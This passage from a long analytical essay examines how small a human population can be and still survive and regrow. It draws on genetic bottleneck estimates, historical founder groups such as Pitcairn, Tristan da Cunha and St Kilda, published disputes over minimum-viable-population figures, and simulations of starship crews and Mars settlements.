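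### What each reading implies for survivors today

If Hu and colleagues are right, people with stone tools and no medicine survived for over 100,000 years at an effective population size that Lande's theory of accumulating mutations treats as dangerous. That would be reassuring about whether a small population can survive, but much less so about whether it can grow back. At 1% growth a year, 1,280 people would become 100,000 in about 440 years, so something must have kept the population small all that time. Survivors today could face a similar limit if the catastrophe left them little usable land. One population's survival also wouldn't show how likely survival was, because ancient populations that died out at the same size left no descendants to sequence.

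If the crash is an artefact, the whole species may never have fallen to a few thousand people, and its long history would then provide little evidence about whether so few could recover. In Cousins and colleagues' divided population, one branch shrank severely while a second stayed large and later rejoined it. That would be a different kind of precedent, because the last few thousand people on Earth would have no second branch to rejoin them.

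The spread out of Africa is the best evidence that a small human population can grow into an enormous one, since most people alive today descend mainly from the groups that left. Those groups already knew how to live by hunting and gathering, and they had new land to move into. Their descendants took tens of thousands of years to reach modern numbers.

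## Small founding groups in human history that grew, stalled or died out

Historians know the founders of a few small populations by name, so they can count them, whereas geneticists have to estimate the number. Some of these groups began with about 30 people and grew quickly, while others that were far larger disappeared.

### Pitcairn and Tristan da Cunha

In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled with a group of Tahitians on Pitcairn, a remote, uninhabited island in the South Pacific. *‘Mutiny on the Bounty’* (Benton, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) gives the number of Tahitian women as 18 in one place and 12 in another. The group also included six Tahitian men, so only 12 women fits the total of 27 settlers in the Pitcairn Islands Study Center's *Census Data*. By 1800 murder, suicide and illness had killed every man except John Adams. Outsiders found the settlement in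 1808, when it had ten women and 23 children besides Adams, according to the CIA's *Pitcairn Islands*.

Pitcairn's population grew from 34 to 193 by 1856, or 3.1% to 3.6% a year, depending on whether the count of 34 dates from 1800, as in the Study Center's list, or from 1808. The Hutterites grew about as fast from about 400 people, but they had doctors and markets. Pitcairn kept growing after losing 14 of its 15 men because most of the women survived and already had children. Losing most of the women would probably have ended the settlement.

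Whalesite's *The Island, the People, and the Pastor* reports that the Tahitian men and three of the mutineers had no children on the island. If the other six mutineers and all ten surviving women were parents, the sex-ratio formula gives an effective size of 4 × 6 × 10/16 = 15. But the population grew 3.1% a year, more than doubling every generation, so the inbreeding coefficient (F) would have levelled off near 0.06, about that of a child of first cousins.

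Three European men settled on Pitcairn in the 1820s and married islanders, which reduced inbreeding. By 1855 their families made up 42 of the 187 inhabitants. The island was also too small for its population. In 1831 the British moved everyone to Tahiti, but they soon returned. In 1856 the British moved all 193 inhabitants to Norfolk Island, and some families later went back. Pitcairn's population grew from 43 in 1864 to 200 in 1936, then fell to 43 by 1996, mostly because islanders left for New Zealand.

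Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, had a similar start. A few soldiers stayed behind when a British garrison left in 1817, shipwrecked sailors joined them, and five women came from St Helena in 1827. The population dropped from 103 to 33 between 1855 and 1857, after a missionary encouraged people to leave. UBC's *The Story of Tristan de Cunha* also reports that fifteen young men drowned in 1885 when their boat capsized on its way to a passing ship. Yet the population grew by an average of about 1.6% a year from its low of 33, reaching 299 in the 1990s.

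The Tristan da Cunha islanders descended from 28 founders and had an average inbreeding coefficient (F) of about 0.045. With three or four lethal equivalents per person, inbreeding at this level would cut survival and fertility by 7% to 9%, and yearly growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Contraception had a larger effect. In *Man and Nature in the Tristan da Cunha Islands*, Wace and Holdgate name it as the main reason why growth slowed after the mid-1950s, as trade and schooling replaced subsistence farming.

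The growth of Pitcairn and Tristan da Cunha shows that a few dozen people can multiply quickly on fertile land without enemies, but not that they could have done so alone for centuries. Pitcairn was out of contact for only 18 years. Ships later brought both islands goods and new settlers, and in 1961 they carried Tristan's whole population to Britain after a volcano erupted.

### The medical price of few founders

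A founder effect occurs when a gene version becomes common because one of a few founders happened to carry it. Asthma on Tristan da Cunha is probably an example. Tests in the 1990s found that 96 of 269 islanders, or 36%, had it. Two of the first settlers, William Glass and his wife, are said to have been asthmatic. Asthma affected 15% of children with no asthmatic parent, 30% of those with one and 50% of those with two.

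Inbreeding does not explain which islanders developed asthma, since the average inbreeding coefficient (F) was 0.045 among those with the disease and 0.046 among the rest. The particular genes the founders brought probably mattered more, though researchers have not identified them with confidence. Ten of the 12 islanders with two copies of one suspected variant had asthma, but the variant made no difference to asthma risk among more than 100,000 people in Britain.

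Other island populations have unusual rates of illness too. On Robinson Crusoe Island, off Chile, a language disorder affects about one child in three, ten times the mainland rate. *The Genetic Population Structure of Robinson Crusoe Island, Chile* reports that a variant in one gene explains 17% of the variation in the trait. On Norfolk Island, *Variants in the human potassium channel gene (KCNN3) are associated with migraine* found migraine in 25.7% of 600 people, compared with about 12% in other populations of European descent. Part of that gap may be because 57% of the participants were women, who get migraine more often than men.

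Tay-Sachs, a rare recessive disease, destroys nerve cells and usually kills before the age of five. About 1 in 30 Ashkenazi Jews carries a gene for it, compared with about 1 in 300 people in most other populations. The chance that both parents are carriers and their child has the disease is 1/30 × 1/30 × 1/4, or 1 in 3,600. At the lower carrier rate it is 1 in 360,000, so a carrier rate ten times higher makes the disease a hundred times more common.

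Nearly 40 inherited diseases are much more common in Finland than elsewhere. One of them, a kidney disease that is fatal in infancy without treatment, affects roughly 1 newborn in 8,000 there. Founder effects can also make a disease rarer. Phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease that damages the brain, is much less common in Finland than in most of Europe, presumably because few of the founders carried it.

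These diseases are terrible for the families affected, but they barely slow population growth. Even 40 diseases that each killed 1 child in 4,000 would together kill 1% of children, far fewer than ordinary infections killed everywhere before modern medicine. A condition like Tristan's asthma could harm a group of survivors more, because it might leave a third of them less able to do heavy work. Tristan's population still grew, even though a visitor in the 1920s already described asthma as the island's most common complaint.

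### Populations cut off for thousands of years

Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago, and its people apparently had no contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived. Most estimates put their number at several thousand. If there were 5,000 of them, with an effective population size of 1,000 to 2,500, they would have lost 7% to 16% of their heterozygosity over 10,000 years, which is not enough to threaten them.

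Aboriginal Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and eating scaled fish several thousand years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that small populations lose difficult skills because they have fewer experts to learn from. Other researchers reply that the changes may have been sensible responses to local conditions. The population survived these changes, but within about thirty years of British colonists' arrival in 1803, violence and disease had reduced it to a few hundred. Aboriginal Tasmanians have descendants today.

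The isolated people of ancient Morocco were probably also numerous. *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* estimates that their ancestors' effective size fell to about 1,400 at some point between 50,000 and 27,000 years ago. Effective size is usually a fifth to a half of the total population, which implies 2,800 to 7,000 people. The estimate is rough because it comes from a single genome. Some of their descendants lived near immigrant farmers for at least 300 years and adopted pottery and cereals, but gained no detectable European ancestry.

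A population of a few thousand can also avoid marriage between close relatives. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* examined 15 people who lived before the slave raids of the 1860s on Rapa Nui (Easter Island), one of the world's most remote inhabited islands. It estimated inbreeding coefficients below 0.02 for all of them, which means that none had closely related parents.

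North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, may be an example of a much smaller isolated group. Vaniver, in *Biodefense Shelters*, puts its population at 50 to 400 and treats its survival as proof that such a society can last for centuries. The evidence is weaker than that, because nobody has taken a proper census or knows when the islanders last married people from neighbouring islands. If they did so even a few times a century, we can learn little from their history about a completely closed group of 100.

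### Settlements that disappeared

Before the mutineers arrived, Polynesians had lived on Pitcairn and nearby Henderson Island. They settled there by the eleventh century, stayed for about 400 years and then vanished. Archaeologists have found imported stone and shell on these islands, which shows that the settlers traded with Mangareva, a larger island about 540 km away. The trade stopped around the time the settlements ended. Polynesians also settled Norfolk Island and, according to Benton and colleagues, quickly abandoned it.

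The Norse colony in Greenland failed at a much larger size. Settlers from Iceland founded it around 985, and it grew to perhaps 2,000 or 3,000 people before disappearing in the fifteenth century. Researchers still debate how much a colder climate, falling demand for walrus ivory, conflict with the Inuit and emigration each contributed. A colony of that size was safe from random swings in births and deaths and from severe inbreeding, but a steady loss of people could have ended it without a sudden disaster. If a population of 2,500 had shrunk by 17 people a year, less than 1% at first, it would have been gone in about 150 years.

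The population of St Kilda, a group of islands off western Scotland, fell from over 100 to 36 in the century before the last residents left in 1930. Clegg (2008), in *Population changes in St Kilda during the 19th and 20th centuries*, found that births never replaced deaths, even without counting emigration and accidents. The main cause was at first tetanus in newborn babies and later low fertility among those who had survived. An infection like newborn tetanus can easily stop a small group from growing. If it killed half of all newborns, and a fifth of the remaining children died before adulthood, women would need about five births each to keep the population steady. Clean treatment of the umbilical cord prevents most such deaths, so survivors of a near-extinction who remembered this would have a large advantage.

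The human record, like the animal one, makes small groups look safer than they are, because groups that died out left no descendants and at most some ruins. Suppose 100 groups of 25 people and ten groups of 200 settle new islands, and 10% of the smaller groups and 80% of the larger ones last. A historian who later visits the surviving communities will find ten that began with 25 people and eight that began with 200. The smaller groups will seem to have done at least as well, even though 90% of them failed.

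Nobody knows what proportion of small founding groups grew, stalled or died out. Europeans found more than a dozen Pacific islands with traces of earlier Polynesian settlement but no inhabitants, and groups whose canoes were lost at sea left no traces. But an abandoned settlement does not prove that its people died. The last St Kildans moved to mainland Scotland, and some Norse Greenlanders may have sailed to Iceland. Emigration contributed to many of these failures, but the last people on Earth would have no other population to join.

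### Did fewer than 100 people settle a continent?

Hanson's groups of about seventy, which became Matheny's "fewer than 100 founders", come from two genetic studies. For the Americas, *On the Number of New World Founders* (Hey 2005) compared the same nine stretches of DNA in people from northeast Asia and in Native Americans. In Hey's model an ancestral population splits in two, and each part then grows or shrinks and may exchange members with the other. In the best fit, the ancestral population had an effective size of about 9,000 and a fraction of 0.008 left for the Americas, which gives about 70.

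The result is very sensitive to that fraction. If 3% of the ancestral population had left instead of 0.8%, the founding effective size would have been 270. Later migration makes the fraction hard to estimate. Hey's best estimates of gene flow between the continents were above one gene copy per generation, although zero gene flow fitted the data almost as well. In test simulations, the method could not determine the size of the founding group once gene flow exceeded half a gene copy per generation. Hey also simulated 500 data sets from the best-fitting history. At most of the nine locations, real Native Americans had more genetic variation than the simulated ones, so either more people founded the population or more arrived later than the model allowed.

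Fagundes, Tagliani-Ribeiro and colleagues (2018), in *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?*, collected the estimates that followed and added their own:

| Data | Founding effective size | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nine DNA regions (Hey) | about 70 | not given |
| Hey's data plus mitochondrial genomes | not given | 1,000–5,400 |
| 401 short repeated sequences | 87 | 42–140 |
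| 50 short DNA regions | 450 | 71–1,280 |
| Over 13,000 variants, Latin Americans of mixed ancestry | 800 | 140–1,600 |
| DNA sequences, Latin Americans of mixed ancestry | at most 150 | not given |
| A further study of people of mixed ancestry | 514 | 316–2,264 |
| Nine other DNA regions (Fagundes and colleagues) | about 250 | 113–3,638 |

The second row shows how much the estimates depend on assumptions about migration. *A Three-Stage Colonization Model for the Peopling of the Americas* (2008) reanalysed Hey's data with different limits on later gene flow and added mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. Its estimates were at least fourteen times as high as Hey's.

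If the effective size was 0.2 to 0.5 times the actual number of people, Hey's estimate of 70 corresponds to 140 to 350 people, and the more recent estimate of 250 corresponds to 500 to 1,250. Only the lowest estimates in the table are compatible with fewer than 100 people, and only if nearly everyone had about the same number of children.

The founders may not have been a single party either. Their ancestors spent thousands of years in Beringia, the land that then joined Siberia to Alaska, while ice blocked the way south. *Novel alleles gained during the Beringian isolation period* (2022) puts the number who entered Beringia at a few thousand. *The role of Beringia in human adaptation to Arctic conditions* (2023) gives a range of several hundred to several thousand, but that range comes from Fagundes and colleagues, so it is not independent support.

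A long stay in Beringia could explain some of the low estimates of founder numbers. Five thousand years at an effective size of 2,000 would remove about 4% of heterozygosity, three times the loss in a founding group of 70 that doubled every generation. Researchers who modelled such a history as a single sudden founding could infer far too few founders. More people also arrived later. Fagundes and colleagues note that one wave of migration cannot account for rare maternal lineages in North America, and genome-wide studies have found later links with Asia.

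The first Americans had a continent of game and no human competitors. Even so, *Updated Three-Stage Model for the Peopling of the Americas* estimates that the effective number of women rose about 80-fold between 16,000 and 12,000 years ago, an average of only 0.11% a year. Like the groups that spread out of Africa, they were also experienced hunters, which most survivors of a modern catastrophe would not be.

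The Polynesian figure counts only women. Rosalind Murray-McIntosh and colleagues estimated in 1998, from mitochondrial DNA, that about 70 women founded the Māori population of New Zealand, with a range of 50 to 100. An equal number of men would bring the total to about 140 adults, plus any children. The settlers arrived around 1300, probably in several canoes, with crops and long experience of settling islands. If 140 to 400 people grew to about 100,000 by the time Captain Cook came in 1769, they increased by an average of 1.2% to 1.4% a year. New Zealand is good evidence that a few hundred well-prepared people can populate a large, empty country, but not that fewer than 100 have done it.

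Researchers have estimated how many founders were needed to populate Sahul, the continent that Australia and New Guinea formed when sea levels were lower, rather than how many arrived. A 2019 model by Corey Bradshaw and colleagues put the minimum at 1,300 to 1,550, as *Papuan mitochondrial genomes and the settlement of Sahul* reports. They could have come together or in smaller groups over several centuries. *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident* uses the figure of 1,300 in arguing that people crossed the sea on purpose, so it does not independently confirm that figure. Its simulations support deliberate voyages because people swept out to sea by chance would have populated Sahul only if unrealistically many had been washed away, unrealistically often.

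Pitcairn's success with 27 settlers is consistent with Bradshaw and colleagues' minimum of 1,300 founders. That minimum is the number needed to keep the risk of nearly dying out to no more than about 10%, so smaller groups can also succeed, but less reliably. Pitcairn's women also raised far more children than foragers usually do, which greatly reduces the number of founders needed.

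## Estimates of the minimum viable population, for animals and for people

Published estimates of the smallest human group that could survive range from 22 to 44,000 people. Most come from population viability analysis (PVA) or similar simulations. Conservation biologists have used PVA on hundreds of species, and in 2010 some concluded that populations in general need at least 5,000 adults. If that held for people, Hanson's threshold of 100 would be at least fifty times too low, and by his formula fatal events would be about five times as frequent.

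### How a viability analysis produces a number

Direct evidence about minimum sizes is rare, because biologists can seldom set up wild populations of different sizes and wait for some to die out. *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* (Traill, Brook and colleagues, 2010) cites a 50-year study of bighorn sheep in which populations of fewer than 50 died out, while those of 100 or more generally persisted. Most other researchers have relied on simulation. In a review of 141 articles on minimum viable populations, 95% used population viability analysis (PVA), which models a population's risk of extinction.

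Some programs, such as the one Vaesen and colleagues used for Neanderthals, track every individual. For a human group, such a program could repeat these steps for each simulated year:

1. It picks the year's conditions at random. A bad year might double everyone's risk of death, and a catastrophe might multiply it by ten.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each person. Someone with a 2% risk of death that year dies if the number is below 0.02.
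3. It pairs the surviving adults according to the chosen marriage rules, then uses more random numbers to settle which women give birth and whether each baby is a girl or a boy.
4. It works out each baby's inbreeding coefficient (F) from the family tree and multiplies the baby's chance of survival by e^(−BF), where B is the inbreeding load.
5. If the population exceeds the carrying capacity (K), it removes the excess or raises the death rate.

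A simulation run ends in extinction when only one sex is left, or in survival when it reaches the target date. The analyst repeats the run many times and estimates the risk of extinction as the share of runs that end that way. The analyst then tries different starting sizes to find the minimum viable population. Suppose 12% of runs end in extinction with 100 people, 4% with 200 and 0.8% with 400. Of those sizes, 200 is the smallest that meets a 95% survival standard, and 400 is the smallest that meets a 99% standard.

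Random error in the result is easy to reduce with more simulation runs. If the true extinction risk is 1%, an estimate from 1,000 runs will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. Errors in the birth and death rates are much harder to fix, especially when a field study was too short to include the worst years.

### The studies behind the 5,000-adult rule

The rule drew on three large studies, by David Reed and colleagues in 2003, Barry Brook and colleagues in 2006, and Lochran Traill and colleagues in 2007.

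| Study | Data | Required chance of survival | Minimum viable population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed, 2003 | Birth and death rates of 102 vertebrate species | 99% for 40 generations | Mean 7,316 adults, median 5,816 |
| Brook, 2006 | Counts over time from 1,198 animal and plant populations | 99% for 40 generations | Median 1,181 |
| Brook, 2006 | The same counts | 90% for 100 years | Median 1,377 |
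| Traill, 2007 | 287 published estimates for 212 species | Adjusted to 99% for 40 generations | Median 4,169 |

Forty human generations last about 1,100 years, so for people the 40-generation standard is close to Shaffer's 99% over 1,000 years.

Reed's team ran a full population viability analysis for each species, including catastrophes and inbreeding. Brook's team fitted five simple growth equations to the counts and left out inbreeding, age structure and chance in individual births and deaths, which helps to explain the lower medians. The 2007 study pooled other researchers' estimates and used a statistical model to adjust them to a common standard.

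In their 2010 paper, Traill and colleagues concluded that populations need "at least 5000 adult individuals". They also reached 5,000 from genetics, by dividing Franklin's long-term effective size of 500 by 0.1, a typical ratio of effective to actual size. The match is partly a coincidence, since the genetic figure is the population needed to keep the ability to adapt, while the simulations measure extinction. For a steady human population, the genetic argument gives only 1,000 to 2,500 people.

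### What the critics found in the data

Flather and colleagues reanalysed the three studies in 2011 and concluded that neither the data nor theory supported a single threshold. Their first objection was to the way Reed's team had corrected for short field studies. Longer studies catch more bad years and so tend to give higher minimums. Reed's team therefore estimated what each species' figure would have been with 40 generations of data:

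corrected minimum = raw minimum × (40/g)^b

Here g is the number of generations studied, and b is the slope of the relationship across all 102 species. Half the species had less than two generations of data, so for them the formula extrapolates more than twentyfold. It also assumes that longer study would raise every species' minimum by the same proportion, and Flather and colleagues know of no theoretical support for this. When they calculated the uncertainty in b alone, the ranges for individual species had lower ends as low as 425 and upper ends as high as 54,712. For 61 of the 102 species, the range did not include 5,000.

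The 2007 study had a similar weakness. Its statistical model adjusted for the required chance of survival, the time span, and whether the original researchers had included inbreeding and catastrophes, but these factors explained only 6.3% of the variation between estimates. Even after adjustment, nine estimates for the grizzly bear ranged from 395 to 44,259. Among the 52 species with more than one estimate, the highest was typically about 15 times the lowest. With this much variation within species, the median across 212 species is a poor guide to the minimum viable population of any one of them.

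The 2006 medians depended on which populations the researchers counted. Of the 1,198 populations, 561 were shrinking, and no starting size makes a steadily shrinking population safe for long. Restricting the analysis to roughly stable populations cut the 40-generation median from 1,181 to 355. Some equations also produced absurd results, such as a minimum of more than a billion rooks. Also removing results above about half a billion lowered the median to 280.

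Flather and colleagues suspected that long-term persistence would take several populations totalling thousands of individuals rather than hundreds, but they thought the uncertainty around any general figure would be about as large as the figure itself.

Brook, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Minimum viable population size*, replied that they had never claimed a universal threshold. Most threatened species lack the data for a model of their own, but conservationists still have to set targets for them. Brook and colleagues argued that a rule of thumb in the thousands was better than expert intuition or no target at all, and that the critics had conceded the main point in their remark about thousands. They also complained that Flather and colleagues had ignored the genetic evidence and offered no better way to make the estimates comparable.

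That is a reasonable defence of a rough target for conservation policy, but it does not correct the statistical problems. Flather's group answered that the reply gave no evidence against the technical problems they had identified. The case for a rule of thumb is also much weaker for humans. Brook and colleagues agree that a robust model of a particular species is better than a general figure, and demographers have birth and death rates for many human societies, including foragers without modern medicine.

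### Simulated hunter-gatherers

Researchers have simulated small human populations since the 1970s. Martin Wobst's 1974 estimate of 175 to 475 people helped establish a "magic number" of about 500 for hunter-gatherer societies. As White explains, Wobst counted the people living within the distance a man had to search to find a wife. The estimate therefore does not measure the risk of extinction. In 40 runs, the count ranged from 79 to 332. Wobst had placed bands of 25 people on a hexagonal grid, so he rounded the counts up to whole rings of bands. One band and its six neighbours make 175 people, and a second ring of 12 bands brings the total to 475.

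The other support for 500 came from the anthropologist Joseph Birdsell, who found that Australian language groups averaged about that size. Many had fewer than 200 members.

White's own minimums of 40 to 140 people come from survival rates, but they are average population sizes during a simulation run, not numbers of founders. Under the strictest marriage rules and the harshest mortality, a population that averaged 140 had started with nearly 600. The model also makes recovery easier for small groups, because it multiplies everyone's risk of death by the current population divided by a target size. A group that falls to half its target therefore has half the usual death rate. That might be realistic for survivors with plenty of land, but it is the opposite of an Allee effect, and the model leaves out disasters and inbreeding depression.

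In 2001, John Moore, another anthropologist, published simulations of groups landing in new territory. His results fit the branching process. Groups of 4 to 60 people always died out when fertility was low, but when it was high, even groups of ten often grew rapidly if they survived an early run of bad luck.

In *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul*, Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues estimated a minimum of 1,300 to 1,550 founders. They combined hunter-gatherers' birth and death rates with a carrying capacity estimated from the region's past plant growth. Their minimum is about ten times White's highest figure, but White used a looser test, counting a population as surviving as long as two people remained.

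### Starship crews

Moore also proposed a crew of 150 to 180 for a 200-year space voyage. The crew would begin as young, childless couples, and women would have children only late in their fertile years, to slow the loss of genetic variation. Marin (2017) tested the plan in *HERITAGE* with a program that simulates each crew member. The simulated crew reached its destination at about a third of its original size, and about 20% of those on board were inbred to some degree.

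The often-quoted figure of 98 people comes from *Computing the minimal crew*, a follow-up in which Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a 6,300-year journey to the nearest known planet outside the solar system. They first kept Moore's fixed limit of about two children per woman. This was too few to replace the crew, so a crew of 150 died out after about 600 years, and even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years.

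Marin and Beluffi then made births depend on the number of people aboard. The ship holds 500 people. Below 450, women have three children on average, between the ages of 32 and 40, and above 450 nobody may conceive. Relatives may not have children together. They simulated 100 journeys for each crew size. About half succeeded with 50 people, 94% to 98% with 68 or more, and all with 98. Even with no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%, so the result does not show that a crew of 98 meets Shaffer's 99% standard.

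The simulated disaster is also a weak test because it strikes 30% of the crew in year 2,500, when any surviving crew has already filled the ship. It never ended a mission. In a sample of ten journeys that began with 60 people, three failed, all within the first thousand years. A plague in the first decades would have been far more dangerous.

The program's genetic assumptions are even more optimistic. With a generation every 36 years, the journey lasts 175 generations, too long for any closed crew to avoid inbreeding, so the program's ban on it presumably covers only recent common ancestors. Even if the effective size were 450, the size of the whole crew, the inbreeding coefficient would reach about 0.18. With three or four lethal equivalents per person, survival and fertility would fall by 23% to 30% unless purging removed some of the harm. With three children per fertile woman and a tenth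 of women infertile, women average about 1.3 daughters, so a loss of that size would leave the crew roughly at replacement or slightly below it. Marin and Beluffi acknowledge that their program leaves out mutation, selection and drift, and they call 98 a lower limit.

At the other extreme, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended in 2014 a crew of 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of only about 150 years. Smith wanted the crew to arrive in good genetic health after five generations and at least one severe catastrophe. His preferred crew of 40,000 has an effective size of 23,400 and would lose about 0.01% of its heterozygosity during the voyage. A crew with an effective size of 500 would lose 0.5%, which would hardly harm anyone.

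Smith's figure therefore includes a very large reserve, and he does not treat it as the minimum for survival on Earth. He told Live Science, in *What's the minimum number of people needed to survive an apocalypse?*, that populations in the low hundreds could probably last for many centuries. According to the same article, Marin and colleagues considered 500 a safer starting crew than 98 in a later study.

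### Mars settlements and a simulation on a blog

In 2020 the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti estimated that a Mars settlement would need at least 110 people to survive without supplies from Earth. He compared the hours of work needed to keep the settlers alive with the hours they had available, and 110 was the size at which the two were equal. A larger settlement needs less work per person because people can share machines and specialists. The calculation does not include births, inbreeding or runs of bad luck.

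The lowest figure, 22, comes from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023). The simulated settlers received supplies from Earth, and the researchers called a settlement stable if it kept at least ten people, or quickly returned to ten, over 28 years. They chose ten as enough to cover four essential jobs that each needed two skills, with some people to spare for emergencies. They ran the simulation five times for each starting size. Twenty-eight years is about one human generation, which is too short to show whether settlers would replace themselves. A group with a 5% risk of failure every 28 years would have about an 84% risk over 1,000 years.

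An informal simulation in the comments on Hanson's blog is closer to the situation of survivors on Earth. With death rates like those of modern Sri Lanka, a population needed about 4,500 people for a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years. When the commenter added bad years, with deaths doubling about once in 15 years and rising tenfold about once in 150, the chance of survival fell to about 50% even with 5,000 people. With average growth of 2% a year, about 500 people were enough, though the commenter thought such growth would require a very benign environment.

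The figure of 4,500 looks too high for a population that replaces itself. In a branching process where women average exactly one surviving daughter, each woman's line has about a 1 in 20 chance of lasting 1,000 years, so about 45 women would give a 90% chance that at least one line survives. The requirement would reach 4,500 people only if the population shrank by about 14% per generation, so the simulation probably had too few births for replacement, although the comment gives no growth rate. The figure of 500 is also puzzling, since about ten women should be enough at 2% growth if chance in individual births and deaths is the only danger.

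### Which assumptions make the difference

| Source | People | Time span | Growth | Disasters | Genetics | Mating rules | Resupply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars model, 2023 | 22 | 28 years | Not tested | Accidents | None | None | Yes |
| White | 40–140 | 400 years | Near zero | None | None | One or several wives, various bans | No |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | Three children per woman until the ship fills | One, affecting 30% | No children between relatives | Random partners, women aged 32–40 | No |
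| Salotti | 110 | Not modelled | Not modelled | None | None | None | No |
| Moore's starship | 150–180 | 200 years | Near zero | None | Late births to slow genetic loss | Young couples | No |
| Wobst | 175–475 | 400 years | Near zero | None | None | Men search outward for a wife | No |
| Blog comment, fast growth | 500 | 1,000 years | 2% a year | Few, if any | None | Not given | No |
| Blog comment, Sri Lankan death rates | 4,500 | 1,000 years | Not given, probably negative | None | None | Not given | No |
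| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | 150 years | Near zero | At least one | Keep nearly all variation | Balanced ages and sexes | No |

The highest figure is 2,000 times the lowest, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Salotti based his estimate on labour, Wobst on the search for a spouse, and Smith on preserving genetic variation. Excluding those three estimates and the one for a resupplied Mars settlement, the figures range from 40 to 4,500, about a hundredfold difference.

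Marriage rules account for only a small part of what remains. White's strictest rules raised the minimum by a factor of two to three.

Growth matters far more. Lande's model of good and bad years shows this when everything else stays the same. In the earlier example, the yearly growth rate had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On that assumption, a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 years requires these carrying capacities:

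| Average growth per year | Carrying capacity needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 17 |
| 1.5% | 45 |
| 1% | 500 |
| 0.75% | 17,000 |

The two smallest figures are too low, because chance in individual births and deaths would also threaten groups of that size. But a change of little more than one percentage point in the growth rate can shift the estimated minimum from a few dozen people to many thousands. Brook's team found the same pattern in animals, with the highest minimums in populations that grew slowly and fluctuated widely in size.

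For people, annual growth of 0.75% means about 1.2 surviving daughters per woman, and 2% means about 1.75. A minimum of 100 or 5,000 people therefore means little without a birth rate, a child death rate and a record of how severe the bad years are.

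## The size and make-up of a single refuge

A closed refuge of 50 people faces the same dangers as one of 5,000, but some of these dangers decline much faster than others as population size increases. The table compares four groups with an ordinary mix of ages, in which a quarter of the people are women of childbearing age. While healthy, each group can grow by 1% a year, which requires about 1.32 surviving daughters per woman. Yearly growth varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as in the earlier examples.

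| Danger | 50 people | 150 | 500 | 5,000 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every female line dies out by chance | 0.1% | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Calculated |
| Bad years ever cut the group to ten, if it is free to grow | 20% | 7% | 2% | 0.2% | Calculated, with assumed variability |
| Inbreeding coefficient (F) after ten generations without growth | 0.18–0.40 | 0.06–0.15 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.002–0.005 | Calculated, with effective size at 0.2–0.5 of the total |
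| Resulting loss of survival and fertility | 24–55% | 9–27% | 3–9% | 1% or less | Calculated, with three or four lethal equivalents |
| Loss of vital skills | Severe | Serious | Moderate | Low | Judgement |

The 0.1% figure applies only if every woman can find a father for her children. Strict monogamy would make a group of 50 far less safe. Such a group has only about a dozen couples, and in Alsmeyer's model the descendants of ten couples die out more than half the time.

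Inbreeding is the main reason not to keep a group at 50 people for centuries. A group that would otherwise grow by 1% a year stops growing once inbreeding reduces survival and fertility by 24%. Even on the most favourable estimate, a group of 50 reaches that point by the tenth generation and can no longer rebuild after a bad year. A group of 150 reaches it only on the pessimistic estimates, and a group of 500 could still grow by at least 0.65% a year.

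A simple calculation supports the judgement about skills. Suppose a group depends on 20 skills, and each expert has a 10% chance of dying within a decade before training a successor. With one expert in each skill, the group has an 88% chance of losing at least one skill in that decade. With three experts in each, the chance is 2%. A group of 50 has about 25 working adults, so each would have to master two or three skills for the group to have three experts in every skill. In a group of 150, each working adult would need to master only one.

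Larger groups also need less work per person. In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, Salotti (2020) estimates the time each settler spends on a task by dividing the hours one isolated settler would need by n^α, where n is the number of settlers and α depends on how easily people can share the task. If α were 0.5, a person in a group of 5,000 would spend a tenth as long on the task as a person in a group of 50. At his minimum of 110 settlers, half of all the work is social, including raising babies and health care. Survivors on Earth would still have to look after children, though they would not have to manufacture air.

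### Women, men and family size

For 100 adults, the formula Ne = 4NmNf/(Nm + Nf) gives an effective size of 100 with equal numbers of men and women, 64 with 80 women and 20 men, and 36 with 90 women and 10 men. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, considers the effect of uneven sexes generally modest, since even a 70:30 split reduces the effective size by only 16%. Chance differences in the numbers of boys and girls reduce it by only one individual on average.

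Extra women also mean extra births, and the uneven ratio lasts only one generation, because their children are about half boys. Suppose each woman has three surviving children and the group can keep expanding:

| Founders | Effective size of founders | Children who grow up | F in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 women, 50 men | 100 | 150 | 0.015 |
| 80 women, 20 men | 64 | 240 | 0.014 |
| 90 women, 10 men | 36 | 270 | 0.019 |

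With 80 women, the larger second generation makes up for the shortage of fathers, and the group's growth is about 32 years ahead. This works only if several women have children with the same man or use donor sperm. Under strict monogamy, the group would have only 20 couples and 60 children, so an even split is safer unless the founders have agreed to one of these arrangements. In a shelter with a fixed number of places, the extra births would have little value.

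A refuge with more men than women should not exclude men to even out the sex ratio. Waples gives the example of a captive group with 10 females and 15 males. Using all of them gives an effective size of 24, while leaving out five males lowers it to 20.

Differences in family size usually matter more. In a stable population of N parents, the effective size (Ne) is about 4N/(Vk + 2), where Vk is the variance in surviving children per parent. With 100 parents, Ne is about 100 if births are random and nearly 200 if every couple has exactly two surviving children (Vk = 0). Equal families double the effective size because they remove one of two about equally strong sources of genetic drift, chance in how many children each parent has. The other source, chance in which of a parent's two gene copies each child inherits, remains.

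No real group would get the full benefit of equal family sizes. If a tenth of couples were infertile and the rest had equal families, Ne would be about 1.6 times N. The benefit is also smaller when families are larger. By the more general formula that Waples gives, perfectly equal families raise Ne by about 50% when parents average three surviving children, and by 20% when they average six.

### Choosing the founders

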